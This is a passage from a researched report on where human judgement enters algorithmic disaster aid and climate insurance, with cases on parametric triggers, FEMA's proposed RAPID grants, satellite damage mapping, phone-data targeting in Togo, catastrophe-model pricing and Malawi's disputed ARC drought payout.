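Schemes also adopt triggers for financial reasons. Start Ready, a sister scheme to the Start Fund, uses fixed triggers for some of the action that would once have gone to the committee. Its managers can estimate how often the triggers will be met, so they can buy reinsurance against a year when payouts exhaust the fund. Financial markets require objective measurements that can be written into a contract, and a committee's judgement doesn't qualify. An agency may therefore give up case-by-case judgement to get insurance, without having found that the committee judged floods badly.

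### A trigger that acts in vain a quarter of the time

Thompson and Gibbins illustrate the problem of blame with a trigger set at a 75% chance of the event. If forecasts are well calibrated, a flood follows three-quarters of those that give a 75% chance. An agency that acts as soon as the probability reaches 75% will therefore act in vain about one time in four, even if the forecast, the trigger and the staff all work as intended. In 20 activations, it should expect about five without a flood. In four activations, the chance of at least one without a flood is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%.

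It would be unfair to blame the person who set the threshold because one activation was wasted, since she accepted that some would be in exchange for time to act. She is responsible for whether 75% was a sensible threshold, and that depends on the costs. Suppose acting costs $100,000 and prevents $150,000 of damage if the flood comes. At a 75% chance of flooding, the expected damage prevented is $112,500, which exceeds the cost of acting. The break-even probability is 100,000 divided by 150,000, or 67%. If acting would prevent $400,000 of damage, the break-even probability falls to 25%, and an agency that waits for 75% will leave people unprepared for many floods in order to avoid false alarms. That seems a worse failing than the occasional wasted delivery, though it attracts less attention.

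She could also be to blame for trusting a forecast that nobody had tested. Thompson and Gibbins distinguish the uncertainty of a single event, which remains even when the probabilities are right, from model error, where the probabilities are wrong. They found that agencies do not routinely evaluate how well a forecast predicts what the trigger depends on, and often choose forecasts by availability and the provider's reputation.

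Experience reveals model error slowly. Two activations in vain out of the first four are weak evidence of a fault, because a perfectly calibrated 75% trigger would do at least that badly about 26% of the time. Ten in vain out of 20 would be strong evidence, since the same trigger would do that badly only about 1.4% of the time, but a district could wait decades for 20 activations. The trigger therefore has to be checked before launch, using old forecasts and records of what happened next. Many disaster-prone places lack those records, so anyone who approves a trigger there also has to accept wide uncertainty about its accuracy.

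Good average performance across a fund's many events also does little for a village whose one flood the trigger misses. One interviewee said the largest problem was mismanaged expectations, because governments assume that any major disaster will bring a payment and lose trust when it doesn't. A scheme's managers can remain answerable for a missed flood if they told people beforehand how often the trigger would miss and arranged help for those cases.

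Two designs restore some judgement. With a graded trigger, a low probability starts cheap and generally useful steps, such as checking staff availability, while expensive steps such as evacuation require a high probability. Some practitioners also wanted a way to withdraw a trigger when the forecast changes. If a person held that power, there would be a human on the loop. Thompson and Gibbins warn that a scheme might then repeatedly activate and withdraw its trigger, and they think a simpler design will usually work better for new schemes.

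### Parametric funding for American states

The United States is considering a similar change for money released after a disaster. FEMA now reimburses state and local governments for work such as clearing debris and rebuilding public facilities, based on damage assessments at each site. In May 2026, a council President Trump set up to review the agency proposed replacing this with a parametric grant called RAPID. *FEMA review council releases final report recommending sweeping changes* (Mattson, 2026) explains that states would receive money within 30 days of a disaster declaration, based on criteria such as wind speed or flood depth. ICMA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Final Report* adds that the federal government would pay between 50% and 75% of the cost, depending on the state's score on performance measures.

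Supporters expect faster money and less paperwork, but Michigan Public's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026) describes the proposal as controversial among disaster experts. E&E News' *Internal report urges Trump to transform disaster aid* covers an earlier draft. The article quotes Carolyn Kousky, an expert on disasters and insurance, who thought speed and flexibility would matter a great deal to states but warned of "too much or too little going out the door". Today, an engineer who inspects a bridge can find that it needs replacing, and the grant can reflect that. Under RAPID, a county whose repairs cost more than the formula allowed would have limited recourse, according to Mattson.

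How much a parametric trigger pays out depends on what it measures. Hurricane Katrina had weakened before it reached Louisiana and did much of its damage by flooding, so a formula based on wind would probably have paid too little, while one based on flood depth might not have. CEPR, a think tank, claims that Katrina's survivors would have received less under a parametric trigger, but RAPID would go to governments, and the council proposed a separate direct payment for survivors. That payment would be only for people whose homes are uninhabitable, and the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026) notes that others might lose help they can get now, for instance with medical or funeral costs.

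RAPID would leave the largest decision to a human, because the formula would apply only after the president had declared a disaster. According to CBS News, the council also wants to use pre-defined measurements to decide which disasters qualify for federal support. But the president already receives advice based on criteria and doesn't have to follow it. *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress* (Frank, 2026) cites a Politico report that in July 2026 Trump denied aid to New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island, which all have Democratic governors, although all four states met the federal requirements.

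Wyoming Public Media's *Colorado extreme weather survivor urges new Congress to act* (2026), also relying on Politico, reports that in his first year back in office Trump approved 23% of requests from states with Democratic leadership and 89% from states with a Republican governor and two Republican senators. These rates don't prove bias by themselves, because some requests follow worse disasters than others. The four denials are better evidence, since those states had met the tests. A president who can depart from a formula can respond to a disaster that the formula handles badly, but can also consider who governs the state.

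The proposal was still only a recommendation in autumn 2026. The Congressional Research Service expects that many changes to the grant programmes would need legislation, though the government could change the declaration criteria without it. The main House bill on FEMA reform passed committee in September 2025, but Davidson (2026), in *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*, reported in mid-July that it had not had a floor vote. Cameron Hamilton became FEMA's administrator in August, with the task of handling the recommendations. Frank reported that Trump had said nothing about them in public. Brown (2026), in *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*, found that states were still unsure in September what help they could count on.

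### From satellite images to a damage map

Once money is available, an agency has to find the places that need it most. SKAI, a damage model from Google, compares images of buildings before and after a disaster. UN Global Pulse, the UN innovation office that leads the project, describes how the UN Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) uses it:

1. Analysts upload satellite images from before and after the disaster and mark the area they want assessed.
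2. Another Google model finds the outline of each building.
3. SKAI gives each building a preliminary damage score, using what it learned from earlier disasters.
4. If analysts want to adapt the model, they label a sample of buildings from the new disaster as damaged or undamaged.
5. They retrain the model on these labels and check the results.

Like the damage model in Florida, SKAI learns from labelled images. A model trained on concrete houses may misclassify damage in a district of tin roofs, so local labels can help. They are optional, so in the first hours an analyst has to decide whether better scores are worth the wait.

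Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025. UNOSAT's system processed images covering 3,776 square kilometres and scored more than 385,000 buildings. The team later compared the results with damage maps analysts had made by hand. The similarity, measured by r² (maximum 1), was between 0.84 and 0.94, and was 0.91 for the badly hit parish of St Elizabeth.

These are good results for ranking places, but r² can be high even when the counts are wrong. If it is the square of an ordinary correlation, as UN Global Pulse seems to describe, it measures how closely the counts on two maps rise and fall together. Suppose analysts find 100, 200 and 400 damaged buildings in three districts and the model finds 50, 100 and 200. The correlation is perfect, although the model has missed half the damaged buildings in each district. An agency could safely use such a map to pick the worst district, but not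 to work out how many families need money. SKAI mainly detects severe damage and destruction, and neither it nor the hand-made maps can show flooding under an intact roof.

### Adding poverty, and choosing seven communities

A damage map doesn't show who can afford to rebuild, so agencies combine it with data on poverty. A simple way is to multiply the number of homes by the share destroyed and the share of households that are poor. If a storm destroys 60% of the 1,000 homes in district A, where 20% of households are poor, the estimate is 120 poor households with destroyed homes. If it destroys 30% of the 1,000 homes in district B, where 70% of households are poor, the estimate is 210. District B therefore ranks above district A on the combined estimate, despite having less damage.

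The multiplication assumes that the storm hit rich and poor homes equally. If poor families live in weaker houses, both estimates are too low. The true figure could be as high as 200 in A, if every poor household lost its home, and 300 in B, if every destroyed home belonged to a poor family. B would stay ahead in this example, but if the estimates were closer, the order could change. A reviewer who sees only the final ranking cannot see this problem. She would need the damage and poverty figures separately, and ideally the advice of someone who has been there.

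GiveDirectly left more of the targeting to people after Melissa than it had in Florida. Its *How we got $650 to 2,500+ families 14 days after Jamaica’s storm* (2026) explains that staff consulted SKAI's assessments and chose seven communities in St Elizabeth, looking for severe damage, high poverty and little access to other aid. Satellites can't detect whether other charities are helping, but staff seem to have chosen well on that point, since 74% of recipients surveyed in January said they had received no other help.

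The team made one short visit, then ran everything remotely. People signed up through a link or QR code that circulated in their communities, and collected about $650 each from Western Union. Most recipients said they knew someone who seemed eligible but had received nothing. The usual reasons were missing documents, limited phone access among older people, and links that expired before people had heard of the programme or believed it was real. Phone scams are common in Jamaica, so many people waited until a neighbour had collected the cash.

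None of these failures came from the damage model, so checking its map more carefully would not have prevented them. Someone at the charity chose how long the links would work, and GiveDirectly says it is now considering more flexible sign-up periods. The survey covered only people who were paid, so it can't show how many others were left out.

UNOSAT instead published its maps for anyone to use. The UN Development Programme used them to estimate that the storm had left 4.8 million tonnes of debris, and Jamaica's prime minister cited the analysis in a briefing to parliament. UNOSAT's analysts could correct the maps, but other organisations decided how to use them, and some may not have known about the maps' weakness with moderate damage.

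### A summary built on the wrong documents

Agencies also use written reports to choose where to help, and software now summarises these reports. GANNET SituationHub, from the non-profit Data Friendly Space, is a language model that writes overviews of a crisis from a stored collection of documents. In July 2026, *Beyond the algorithm*, by Mahanta and Johnson, described several of its failures. Because the article is the provider's own account, it is unusually frank but offers no independent confirmation of how well the corrections worked.

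After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the system took in government propaganda that looked like ordinary crisis news, and some of it reached the analysis. The Myanmar Information Management Unit, a separate body, flagged it during a manual review, and the provider's staff removed it. In another case, the system cited a UNICEF document but took its facts from a similar report on Cameroon because the files had been mislabelled. A reviewer who opens the source or knows the country can catch errors like these, but one who reads only the summary probably won't, because an incorrect summary reads as fluently as a correct one.

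In the Occupied Palestinian Territories, the system kept treating Gaza and the West Bank as one area, which hid how severe conditions were in Gaza and misdescribed the different needs in the West Bank. Analysts could fix the propaganda by case review, but checking sentences one by one would not have solved this problem, because each sentence might have had a sound source. The team had to change the rule by reconfiguring the system to report by governorate, a smaller administrative area.

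Mahanta and Johnson argue that when people keep the final decision, responsibility for harm rests with human judgement. Providers have an obvious interest in that conclusion. But an analyst who never learned that the system pooled two territories could not have controlled the effect on her ranking, and most of the responsibility would stay with the people who set up the system. Mahanta and Johnson partly concede this, warning that people who don't understand a system can become "passive validators". They recommend light checks on background information and deeper review of anything that directly affects where aid goes. They don't report how many errors reviewers missed, which would be more useful to anyone copying the arrangement.

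### Paying people by their phone records in Togo

The best-studied case of choosing households by algorithm is Novissi, which Togo's government launched in 2020, during the pandemic, to send cash to people's mobile phones. The programme first used occupation and location to decide who qualified. The government then wanted to reach the poorest people in the countryside, but it had no complete register of household incomes, and sending interviewers from door to door would have spread the virus.

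In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the method they developed with the government and GiveDirectly. They first used satellite images and survey data to estimate poverty across the country, and the programme focused on the 100 poorest cantons, which are small administrative districts. They then surveyed several thousand phone users and trained a model to predict how poor each person was from their phone records, including calls, texts and mobile data use. They applied the model to other subscribers, and the programme paid those in the chosen cantons who were estimated to be living on less than $1.25 a day.

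The phone method missed about 53% of the poorest people it was meant to reach (its exclusion error), but the other methods available to the government, such as paying by area or occupation, would have missed between 59% and 78%. The programme could pay roughly 29% of people in those cantons, so a lottery would have missed about 71% of the poorest. The phone method reduced exclusion errors by between 4% and 21% compared with the geographic options. Its errors were 9% to 35% higher than those of methods based on a full social register, but that comparison was hypothetical.

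These figures cover only people who had phones and answered a survey. People without phones could not enrol, so the share of all poor people left out was higher. A case reviewer could have confirmed that a woman's score was above the cut-off, but she could not have told from a list of calls whether the woman was poor, and the programme was trying to avoid home visits. The decisions people could meaningfully make were which cantons to choose, where to set the cut-off and whether to use phones at all. Aiken and colleagues compared the method with real alternatives, which gave the government good grounds for those choices, better than most agencies have.

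Later research suggests that targeting aid with phone data works better in some places than in others. *Program targeting with machine learning and mobile phone data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2023) found that phone records in Afghanistan identified the very poorest households almost as accurately as survey measures of wealth and consumption. Combining phone and survey data was more accurate than using either alone. *Probing the limits of mobile phone metadata for poverty prediction and impact evaluation* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Blumenstock and colleagues) reported weaker results in Haiti. One plausible reason is that phone habits distinguish rich from poor better than poor from very poor, which is the distinction a relief programme in a poor district needs.

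*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, by Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, compares phone records in Bangladesh with nominations by neighbours and with a proxy means test, which estimates income from things such as housing and possessions. The proxy means test was the most accurate, but it requires a visit to every household. If a visit costs $5, it is probably worth paying for when the grant is $300, but it would cost a third as much as a $15 grant.

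### Errors in the rule itself

Relief decisions can be correct in every individual case and still produce an unfair result. After hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, Louisiana's Road Home programme gave homeowners grants to rebuild. Each grant was based on the cost of repairs or the home's value before the storm, whichever was lower, minus insurance and other aid, up to $150,000. Suppose two identical houses in different neighbourhoods each need $120,000 of repairs, and neither owner has insurance. If one house was worth $200,000 before the storm, its owner gets the full $120,000. If the other was worth $70,000, its owner gets $70,000 and has to find another $50,000.

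Homes in Black neighbourhoods of New Orleans tended to be worth less than similar homes in white ones, so the formula left many Black owners with larger gaps between their aid and their repair costs. A reviewer could have checked the repair estimate, the valuation and the arithmetic and found nothing wrong. Fair-housing campaigners and homeowners sued, the state added money for owners on low incomes, and a settlement in 2011, six years after Katrina, provided up to $62 million more. ProPublica's *The Federal Program to Rebuild After Hurricane Katrina Shortchanged the Poor* (2022), a joint investigation with Louisiana newsrooms, found that people in the poorest parts of New Orleans had to cover 30% of their rebuilding costs after all aid, compared with 20% in the richest.

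Texas made a similar mistake with places. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, its General Land Office ran a competition for federal flood-protection money. When it announced about $1 billion of awards in 2021, Houston and surrounding Harris County got nothing, although Harvey had flooded them badly. One part of the score rewarded projects that would benefit a large share of the applicant's population. A drainage project that protects 9,000 people in a city of 2.3 million helps 0.4% of residents, while one that protects a whole town of 400 helps 100%. The town's project scores far higher on this measure, even though it protects fewer than a twentieth as many people.

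In March 2022, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) found that the competition had discriminated against Black and Hispanic residents, who were concentrated in the places that lost out. The Land Office rejected the finding and pointed out that HUD had approved its plan beforehand. That approval weakens the case for relying on rule approval, because HUD had the rule in writing and still missed its effect. Testing the scoring sheet on a few imaginary projects, including a large one in Houston, would have revealed the effect in an afternoon. Local outrage got results sooner than any appeal. Within days, the Land Office said it would seek $750 million for Harris County.

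### How FEMA applicants appeal

An American household that FEMA turns down can ask for a case review. Survivors may appeal any decision or award amount by sending documents such as receipts, repair estimates or a property deed (FEMA, 2024). The decision letter gives the reason for a refusal and lists documents that may help. Applicants have 60 days from the date of that letter to appeal, according to further advice from FEMA (2024).

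Many people have reason to consider it. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, a 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, gives figures for four recent disasters up to September 2025:

| Disaster | Applications | Applicants who received aid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Helene | 1,515,910 | 815,483 | 54% |
| Hurricane Milton | 1,078,702 | 300,891 | 28% |
| Los Angeles wildfires, 2025 | 274,663 | 35,027 | 13% |
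| Texas floods, July 2025 | 10,645 | 3,752 | 35% |

Some of the other 1.7 million applications were rightly refused. Insurance may have covered the losses, or the applicants may not have qualified. But if even 5% of the unsuccessful applicants should have received aid, that would be about 86,000 households.

The success rate of appeals is harder to establish, and FEMA does not appear to publish one for the programme as a whole. Fox 4 interviewed a specialist at SBP, a non-profit that helps people appeal, about her organisation's success rate, but that rate covers people with expert help, who probably do better than those who write alone. Even an official rate would not show what share of all refusals are changed on appeal. If FEMA refused 100,000 people, 5,000 appealed and 2,000 won, the success rate would be 40%, but appeals would have changed only 2% of the refusals, and nobody would have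 looked again at the 95,000 that were not appealed.

Some of those 95,000 may have misunderstood the letter. In 2020, GAO recommended that FEMA make clear that an "ineligible" decision might not be final, and FEMA acted on this. It also simplified its appeals process in March 2024. But survivors of Helene, Milton and the Texas floods still faced long waits on the helpline, and many never reached anyone.

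Appeals work well when the applicant can supply what the first reviewer lacked, such as a missing receipt or a correct address. But a family living in an inherited house without a registered title cannot meet a rule that requires a deed, so an appeal does little to help them. FEMA changed its rule in 2021 and now accepts a written declaration of ownership for such homes as a last resort.

A household can't appeal if no one has made a decision about its own case. After floods in Texas in July 2026, the federal government agreed to help pay for debris removal and public repairs in 19 counties but refused aid to individuals, according to FOX 7 Austin's *FEMA refuses assistance to Texans hit by Hill Country flooding* (2026). The governor could appeal on behalf of the state, but a flooded family in Kerrville had no application to be refused, and so no decision letter to appeal within the 60 days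 allowed.

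## Where human judgement enters climate insurance

An insurer sets the price of a family's flood or storm insurance, decides whether to offer or renew the policy, and works out what to pay after a disaster. A human reviewer can fairly easily reverse a mistaken refusal to renew. Changing one customer's price is harder, and often unlawful, because insurers have to charge similar customers alike. With parametric insurance, changing a payout means departing from the contract after the weather is known.

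### From simulated floods to a premium

Most houses have never had a serious flood, so their own history is a poor guide to what one would cost. Insurers use catastrophe models instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program*, modellers first simulate thousands of possible events, each with a yearly probability and an affected area, and calculate how severe each would be at a given location. The model then uses the depth of water at a house to estimate the damage and what the insurer would owe.

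Suppose only three simulated floods could reach a house worth $250,000.

| Flood | Chance in a year | Share of value lost | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 5% | 8% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Deep | 1% | 30% | $75,000 | $750 |
| Extreme | 0.2% | 50% | $125,000 | $250 |

The last column adds up to an expected annual loss of $2,000. The insurer has to charge more than that. If it adds 20% for the capital it holds against a year when many houses flood together, the figure becomes $2,400. If expenses take a fifth of every premium, the premium is $2,400 divided by 0.8, or $3,000.

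Another model might put the chance of the deep flood at 2%. The expected loss would then be $2,750 and the premium $4,125 for the same house. A century of records with one or two deep floods can't show which model is right, so somebody at the insurer has to choose between them or average them. People also choose the 20% loading, and they could defend a range of values.

An employee who reviewed this one premium could correct the facts about the house, but could not tell from the file whether the deep flood comes once in 50 years or once in 100. She usually could not lower the price for a struggling family either. To protect customers from favouritism, American states generally require insurers to charge the rates they have filed with the regulator.

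### Caps, subsidies and the fight over Risk Rating 2.0

Under Risk Rating 2.0, the federal flood programme's pricing method, many households' bills depend more on their old premium and Congress's limit on yearly increases than on the model. Suppose the family in the example now pays $1,000. Its premium would take seven yearly increases to reach $3,000 at the 18% limit for a primary residence, or five at the 25% limit for a second home. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026) cites a GAO estimate that 95% of policies may not reach their full price until 2037.

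The slow increases have still driven customers away. AP's *Millions who need flood insurance the most don't have it* reports that the number of policies has fallen by roughly 500,000 in five years, and that prices are a big factor. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a budget watchdog, cites a December 2025 study that estimated the new method reduced new policies by 11–39% and renewals by 5–13%. The losses were larger in poorer areas.

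A premium can match a family's risk exactly and still be more than the family can pay, so these figures don't show that the prices are wrong. Zoe Middleton of the Union of Concerned Scientists told CBS News that the problem was affordability rather than how FEMA calculates risk, and that Congress should require affordable cover. Somebody has to decide whether the family, other policyholders or taxpayers should pay, and checking individual premiums will not settle that.

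*Trump administration fights Republican effort to lower flood insurance costs* (Frank, 2026) describes a lawsuit that ten Republican-led states began in 2023 against FEMA's method for pricing flood insurance. A judge declined to dismiss the case in 2024. In July 2026 the Trump administration asked again for dismissal, noting that the president's review council had advised FEMA to keep the method. Both sides are due to submit briefs in November. Homeowners who think the formula is unfair have therefore been paying under it for more than three years without a ruling.

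Homeowners also lack the information they need to question their bills. According to The Advocate's *Louisiana lawmakers pan GAO report on FEMA flood insurance pricing*, GAO faulted FEMA for not telling policyholders which factors it uses and how heavily it weighs each one. If a family knew that the height of its lowest floor had added $400 to its bill, it would have a reason to check the measurement.

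### California's review of catastrophe models

California puts human judgement into prices more directly, though for wildfire rather than flood. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, an elected insurance commissioner has to approve home insurance rates before insurers can charge them. Insurers used to base the catastrophe part of their wildfire rates on an average of at least 20 years of past losses. Since the start of 2025 they have been able to use a catastrophe model if the state's Department of Insurance has reviewed it. The department completed its first reviews, of models from Verisk, Moody's and Karen Clark & Company, in summer 2025.

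This is rule approval in two stages. Specialists first examine the model, then the department reviews each insurer's request to use it in setting rates. In return for allowing models, the commissioner generally requires large insurers that use them to commit to covering homes in high-risk areas at 85% or more of their statewide market share. A company with 10% of the state's market would need at least 8.5% of the market in those areas. The 85% figure is a political bargain between higher prices and wider cover, which a model could not have produced.

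The weakness of such a review is that modelling firms treat much of their work as confidential, and outsiders who take part have to keep it secret. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, objected that homeowners would pay prices based on models they could not examine. Reviewers can fairly be held responsible for approving a model because they have seen how it works, but homeowners have to trust the reviewers' judgement.

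A 2022 California regulation requires insurers that use wildfire risk scores to tell homeowners their score and let them appeal it. A homeowner who has cleared the brush around her house can show that the insurer's data are out of date. She can't use the appeal to argue that the model exaggerates how far embers travel, because the department reviews that question.

### When an insurer refuses to renew because of an aerial photograph

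The Congressional Research Service notes that FEMA may deny federal flood cover only where a state or community has declared a building in violation of floodplain rules, whereas private insurers can decline to renew when they think the risk has grown. Many private insurers now check the condition of roofs and gardens in photographs from aircraft, drones or satellites, often using software that scores it.

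Most of what is publicly known about the mistakes comes from complaints and journalism. In April 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported on Cindy Picos, a Californian whose insurer, CSAA, declined to renew her policy after aerial images suggested that her roof had reached the end of its life. She paid for an inspection, which found that the roof had about ten years left, but CSAA did not change its decision. Such cases don't show how common the mistakes are, and insurers do not appear to have published error rates.

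Mistakes could be common among flagged homes even if the software is good. Suppose an insurer scans 200,000 roofs, of which 5% are in bad condition. The software flags 90% of the bad roofs and wrongly flags 4% of the sound ones. That makes 9,000 correct flags and 7,600 mistaken ones, so 46% of the flagged roofs are sound. An employee who checks the same photograph may make the same mistake, for example by taking a stain for damage. Sending an inspector to every flagged house at $150 a visit would cost about $2.5 million, or roughly $12 for each insured home. It would be sensible to have people review only the refusals, because a family that loses its cover may have to find another insurer within weeks.

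American regulators mostly don't require such a visit. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and roughly half the states had issued it in some form by 2025. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for governing AI, test for errors and unfair discrimination, oversee their vendors and tell customers that they use AI. How strict the controls should be depends partly on how much people take part in the final decision. The bulletin does not require a person to approve each refusal to renew, or set a procedure for correcting a photograph.

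Homeowners have to rely mainly on older laws about notice. In California, for example, an insurer must generally give 75 days' warning and a reason. This helps only if the reason is specific enough to dispute. A homeowner can answer "condition of roof" with an inspection report, but has nothing to disprove if the reason is "does not meet our guidelines". Even a good report may not help if nobody at the company has a duty to reconsider, as Picos found. The EU's AI Act would not help either, because its insurance entry covers only life and health policies.

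### A drought that the model missed

Mistakes at the payout stage can affect a whole country. In 2015 Malawi's government bought drought cover for the coming season from African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union agency with its own insurance company. According to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, Malawi paid $4.7 million. It would receive money if ARC's model, Africa RiskView, estimated that a drought had affected more than 1.39 million people and would cost over $58.58 million to respond to. Above that threshold, by Reeves's calculation, the policy covered about 27% of the modelled cost, up to a limit of $30 million.

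The model compared satellite estimates of rainfall, in ten-day periods, with the water a typical maize crop would need, and calculated the shortfall. It then used information about poverty and vulnerability to estimate how many people the shortfall would affect and what it would cost to help them.

The rains came late that season, with long dry spells and unusual heat. According to e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), which the British government funded, the model indicated in mid-season that millions of people would be affected (the evaluation gives both 2 million and 4 million). Several weeks of heavy rain then brought the estimate down to about 20,000, far below the level for a payout.

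Officials could see that crops had failed. In April 2016, the month the president declared an emergency, the scheme's government coordinator and other members of its technical working group refused to sign the end-of-season report. In May, an official assessment supported by UN agencies found that 6.5 million people would need food aid. Reeves adds that the model had placed its 20,594 affected people in two central districts, while the field assessment found that the south was worst hit.

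ARC and Malawian officials visited three districts, then ARC hired a researcher from a university in Lilongwe. He studied five districts in May and carried out a national survey in August and September. The model was set for maize varieties that take 120–140 days to mature, but the survey found that farmers had increasingly switched to varieties that take about 90. Slower varieties can recover when rain returns after a dry spell, so the model counted the later heavy rain as relief, although most farmers weren't growing those varieties. The faster maize had been flowering during a three-week dry spell, and the heavy rain came too late to save it.

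African Risk Capacity (ARC) changed the crop setting, and the estimate rose to about 2 million people. On 14 November 2016, ARC announced that it had issued an amended policy and was processing a payment of about $8.1 million (African Risk Capacity, 2016). The money arrived in January 2017.

### What the human check achieved

The officials who refused to sign got Malawi a payment it would not have received under the original policy. Like the child-protection workers in Pennsylvania who noticed faulty risk scores, they had evidence that the model lacked, because their own staff had been in the fields. The rainfall data alone would have given them no reason to object, since ARC found that the satellite figures agreed with Malawi's rain gauges.

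The investigation may not have found the whole fault. e-Pact points out that the researcher's report recorded low yields for both fast- and slow-growing maize, and that 53% of farmers thought heat had made the dry spells worse. The model did not use actual temperatures. It also compared each season's rain with the median of the previous five seasons, several of which had been dry. According to Reeves, only two districts therefore counted as abnormally dry, and a ten-year comparison would have raised the number of people counted as affected.

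Everyone knew by then what a believable answer looked like, and if an analyst can adjust the crop, the temperature and the comparison period, one of those changes will probably produce it. The corrected model came closer to the truth in 2016, but that is weak evidence that it would do so in the next drought. Running it on earlier seasons, good and bad, would be a stronger test.

The corrected figure was still less than a third of the 6.5 million in the official assessment. Some of that difference was intended. The policy covered the effects of one season's drought, but earlier floods, a previous poor harvest and high food prices had also left people hungry.

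### What the delay cost, and ARC's reply

Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May 2016 and start distributing food by August. The payout came about eight months late, near the end of the year in which people needed help. Reeves argues that the country effectively made an economic loss, because late aid costs more than early aid. In cash terms, Malawi received $3.4 million more than it had paid, so his conclusion depends on how much the delay raised the cost of helping, which nobody seems to have measured for this payout. e-Pact reports that knowing the money was coming helped the government find other funds for cash transfers, though the evaluators had not yet confirmed this effect.

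Even if it had arrived on time, the $8.1 million payment would have covered only about 2% of the response, which the government estimated would cost $395 million. In Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance 'too little, too late' for Malawi drought, report finds*, ARC replied that insurance was never meant to be a "panacea" and that the money helped to pay for cash transfers and refill grain reserves. That is a fair reply to complaints about the size of the payment, since the policy was capped at $30 million, but a weaker one to complaints about the delay, since speed was the main reason for buying insurance instead of waiting for donors.

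Of ActionAid's criticisms, the one about procedure is the most relevant to human review. ARC confirmed to Reeves that it had no set process for reviewing a decision not to pay. A senior Malawian official told him that ARC's secretariat had refused a review and that the government had to take its case to the board. In September a newspaper reported that the two sides had agreed on $4 million, which suggested bartering to Reeves. ARC denied any negotiation and said they had only agreed to correct the crop. Without a published procedure, outsiders had no good way to tell which account was right. Another government with a worse drought but less press attention might have received nothing.

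### Who was responsible for the maize

In 2016, ARC attributed the mistake to "national input data", which suggested that Malawi was responsible. The settings were in a sense Malawi's own, because the working group had helped to choose them, and some of its members accepted responsibility for that reason. The government also had the information it needed. According to e-Pact, a state subsidy programme had given free fast-maturing seed to about 1.8 million people, so one part of the government was distributing the type of maize that was missing from the model.

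But ARC had designed the model, knew it better than anyone in Malawi and sold the insurance. Some members of the working group said they had been uncomfortable with the settings and had no chance to advise against buying the policy, although others remembered a consensus. The evaluators found that the model was so complex that ARC's experts did much of the work behind the scenes. They also thought agronomists had too little input into the process. They concluded that ARC and the government should share responsibility.

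That seems right, but the working group and ARC were responsible for different things. The working group should have asked what farmers were planting, which any agricultural officer could have told them. ARC should have known how much depended on the answer and told the group. *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness Analysis Framework & Application to Africa RiskView* (Bavandi, 2017), a World Bank study done with ARC's help after the drought, warned that users may not realise how far a few critical inputs can skew the results. It recommended giving each country a list of the three or four that matter most. With such a list, an official could have spent an afternoon checking the maize setting instead of a few minutes on every setting.

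African Risk Capacity (ARC) adopted much of this advice. In *Planned Improvements in Quality Assurance and Control to Africa RiskView* (2017), it promised tests of how sensitive the results are to each input, a checklist, and an outside committee of specialists to review each country's settings. It also set a later start date for policies in southern and eastern Africa, to leave more time for checking. These measures improve how the rule is approved before the season, but none gives a government a way to contest the result afterwards.

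Malawi did not buy a policy for the following season, but it later bought insurance again. AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million* (2024) reports a payment in August 2024, after another El Niño drought. The time from the harvest to this payment was about as long as the first payment should have taken to reach people as food.

### Jamaica's bond in two hurricanes

Letting officials reopen a payout is difficult because other people's money is at stake, though forbidding it may seem perverse when a model is plainly wrong. ARC had passed on more than half of its drought risk for that season to international reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. Reeves also reports that the German government, one of ARC's main financial backers, insisted in November 2016 that the case must not become a precedent for negotiating payouts when the agreed conditions had not been met.

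Jamaica's catastrophe bond, issued by the World Bank in 2024, shows what investors want instead. Investors put up $150 million and would lose some or all of it if a severe enough hurricane struck during four hurricane seasons. In return, they earned interest about seven percentage points above the rate on US Treasury debt, according to CVF-V20 (2024), a group of countries vulnerable to climate change. The bond divided Jamaica and the sea around it into 19 boxes, each with a threshold for the air pressure at the centre of a storm, which is generally lower in stronger storms. Investors would lose money only if a hurricane crossed a box with its central pressure at or below that box's threshold.

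Hurricane Beryl passed close to the south coast in July 2024, and the government declared the whole island a disaster area. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the storm crossed six boxes, but its pressure did not fall to the required level in any of them. In Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn't trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024), Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's estimated that the pressure had been one or two millibars too high in one or two places. By that estimate, slightly lower pressure would have triggered at least the minimum payout of 30%, or $45 million.

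The same bond worked as intended in October 2025. Hurricane Melissa was much stronger over the island, and the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) records that AIR Worldwide, an outside firm, confirmed the full $150 million payout nine days after landfall. The firm only had to compare the storm's path and pressure, reported by the US National Hurricane Center, with the table in the contract. Nobody had to inspect a house or decide whether Jamaica deserved the money, so investors had no discretionary decision to dispute.

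People still used judgement in both storms. Forecasters at the hurricane center estimate a storm's central pressure from aircraft and other observations, and an estimate two millibars lower might have cost investors $45 million after Beryl. But the forecasters do this work for every Atlantic storm and have no stake in the bond. The judgement with the largest effect on Jamaica came earlier, when its government and advisers agreed on the boxes and thresholds.

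### The price of a second look

If Jamaica had been able to ask a committee to pay after Beryl, the members would have had to choose between a damaged country and wealthy investors, and many people would have thought less of them for refusing. Investors would expect that pressure to pay and charge more because of it.

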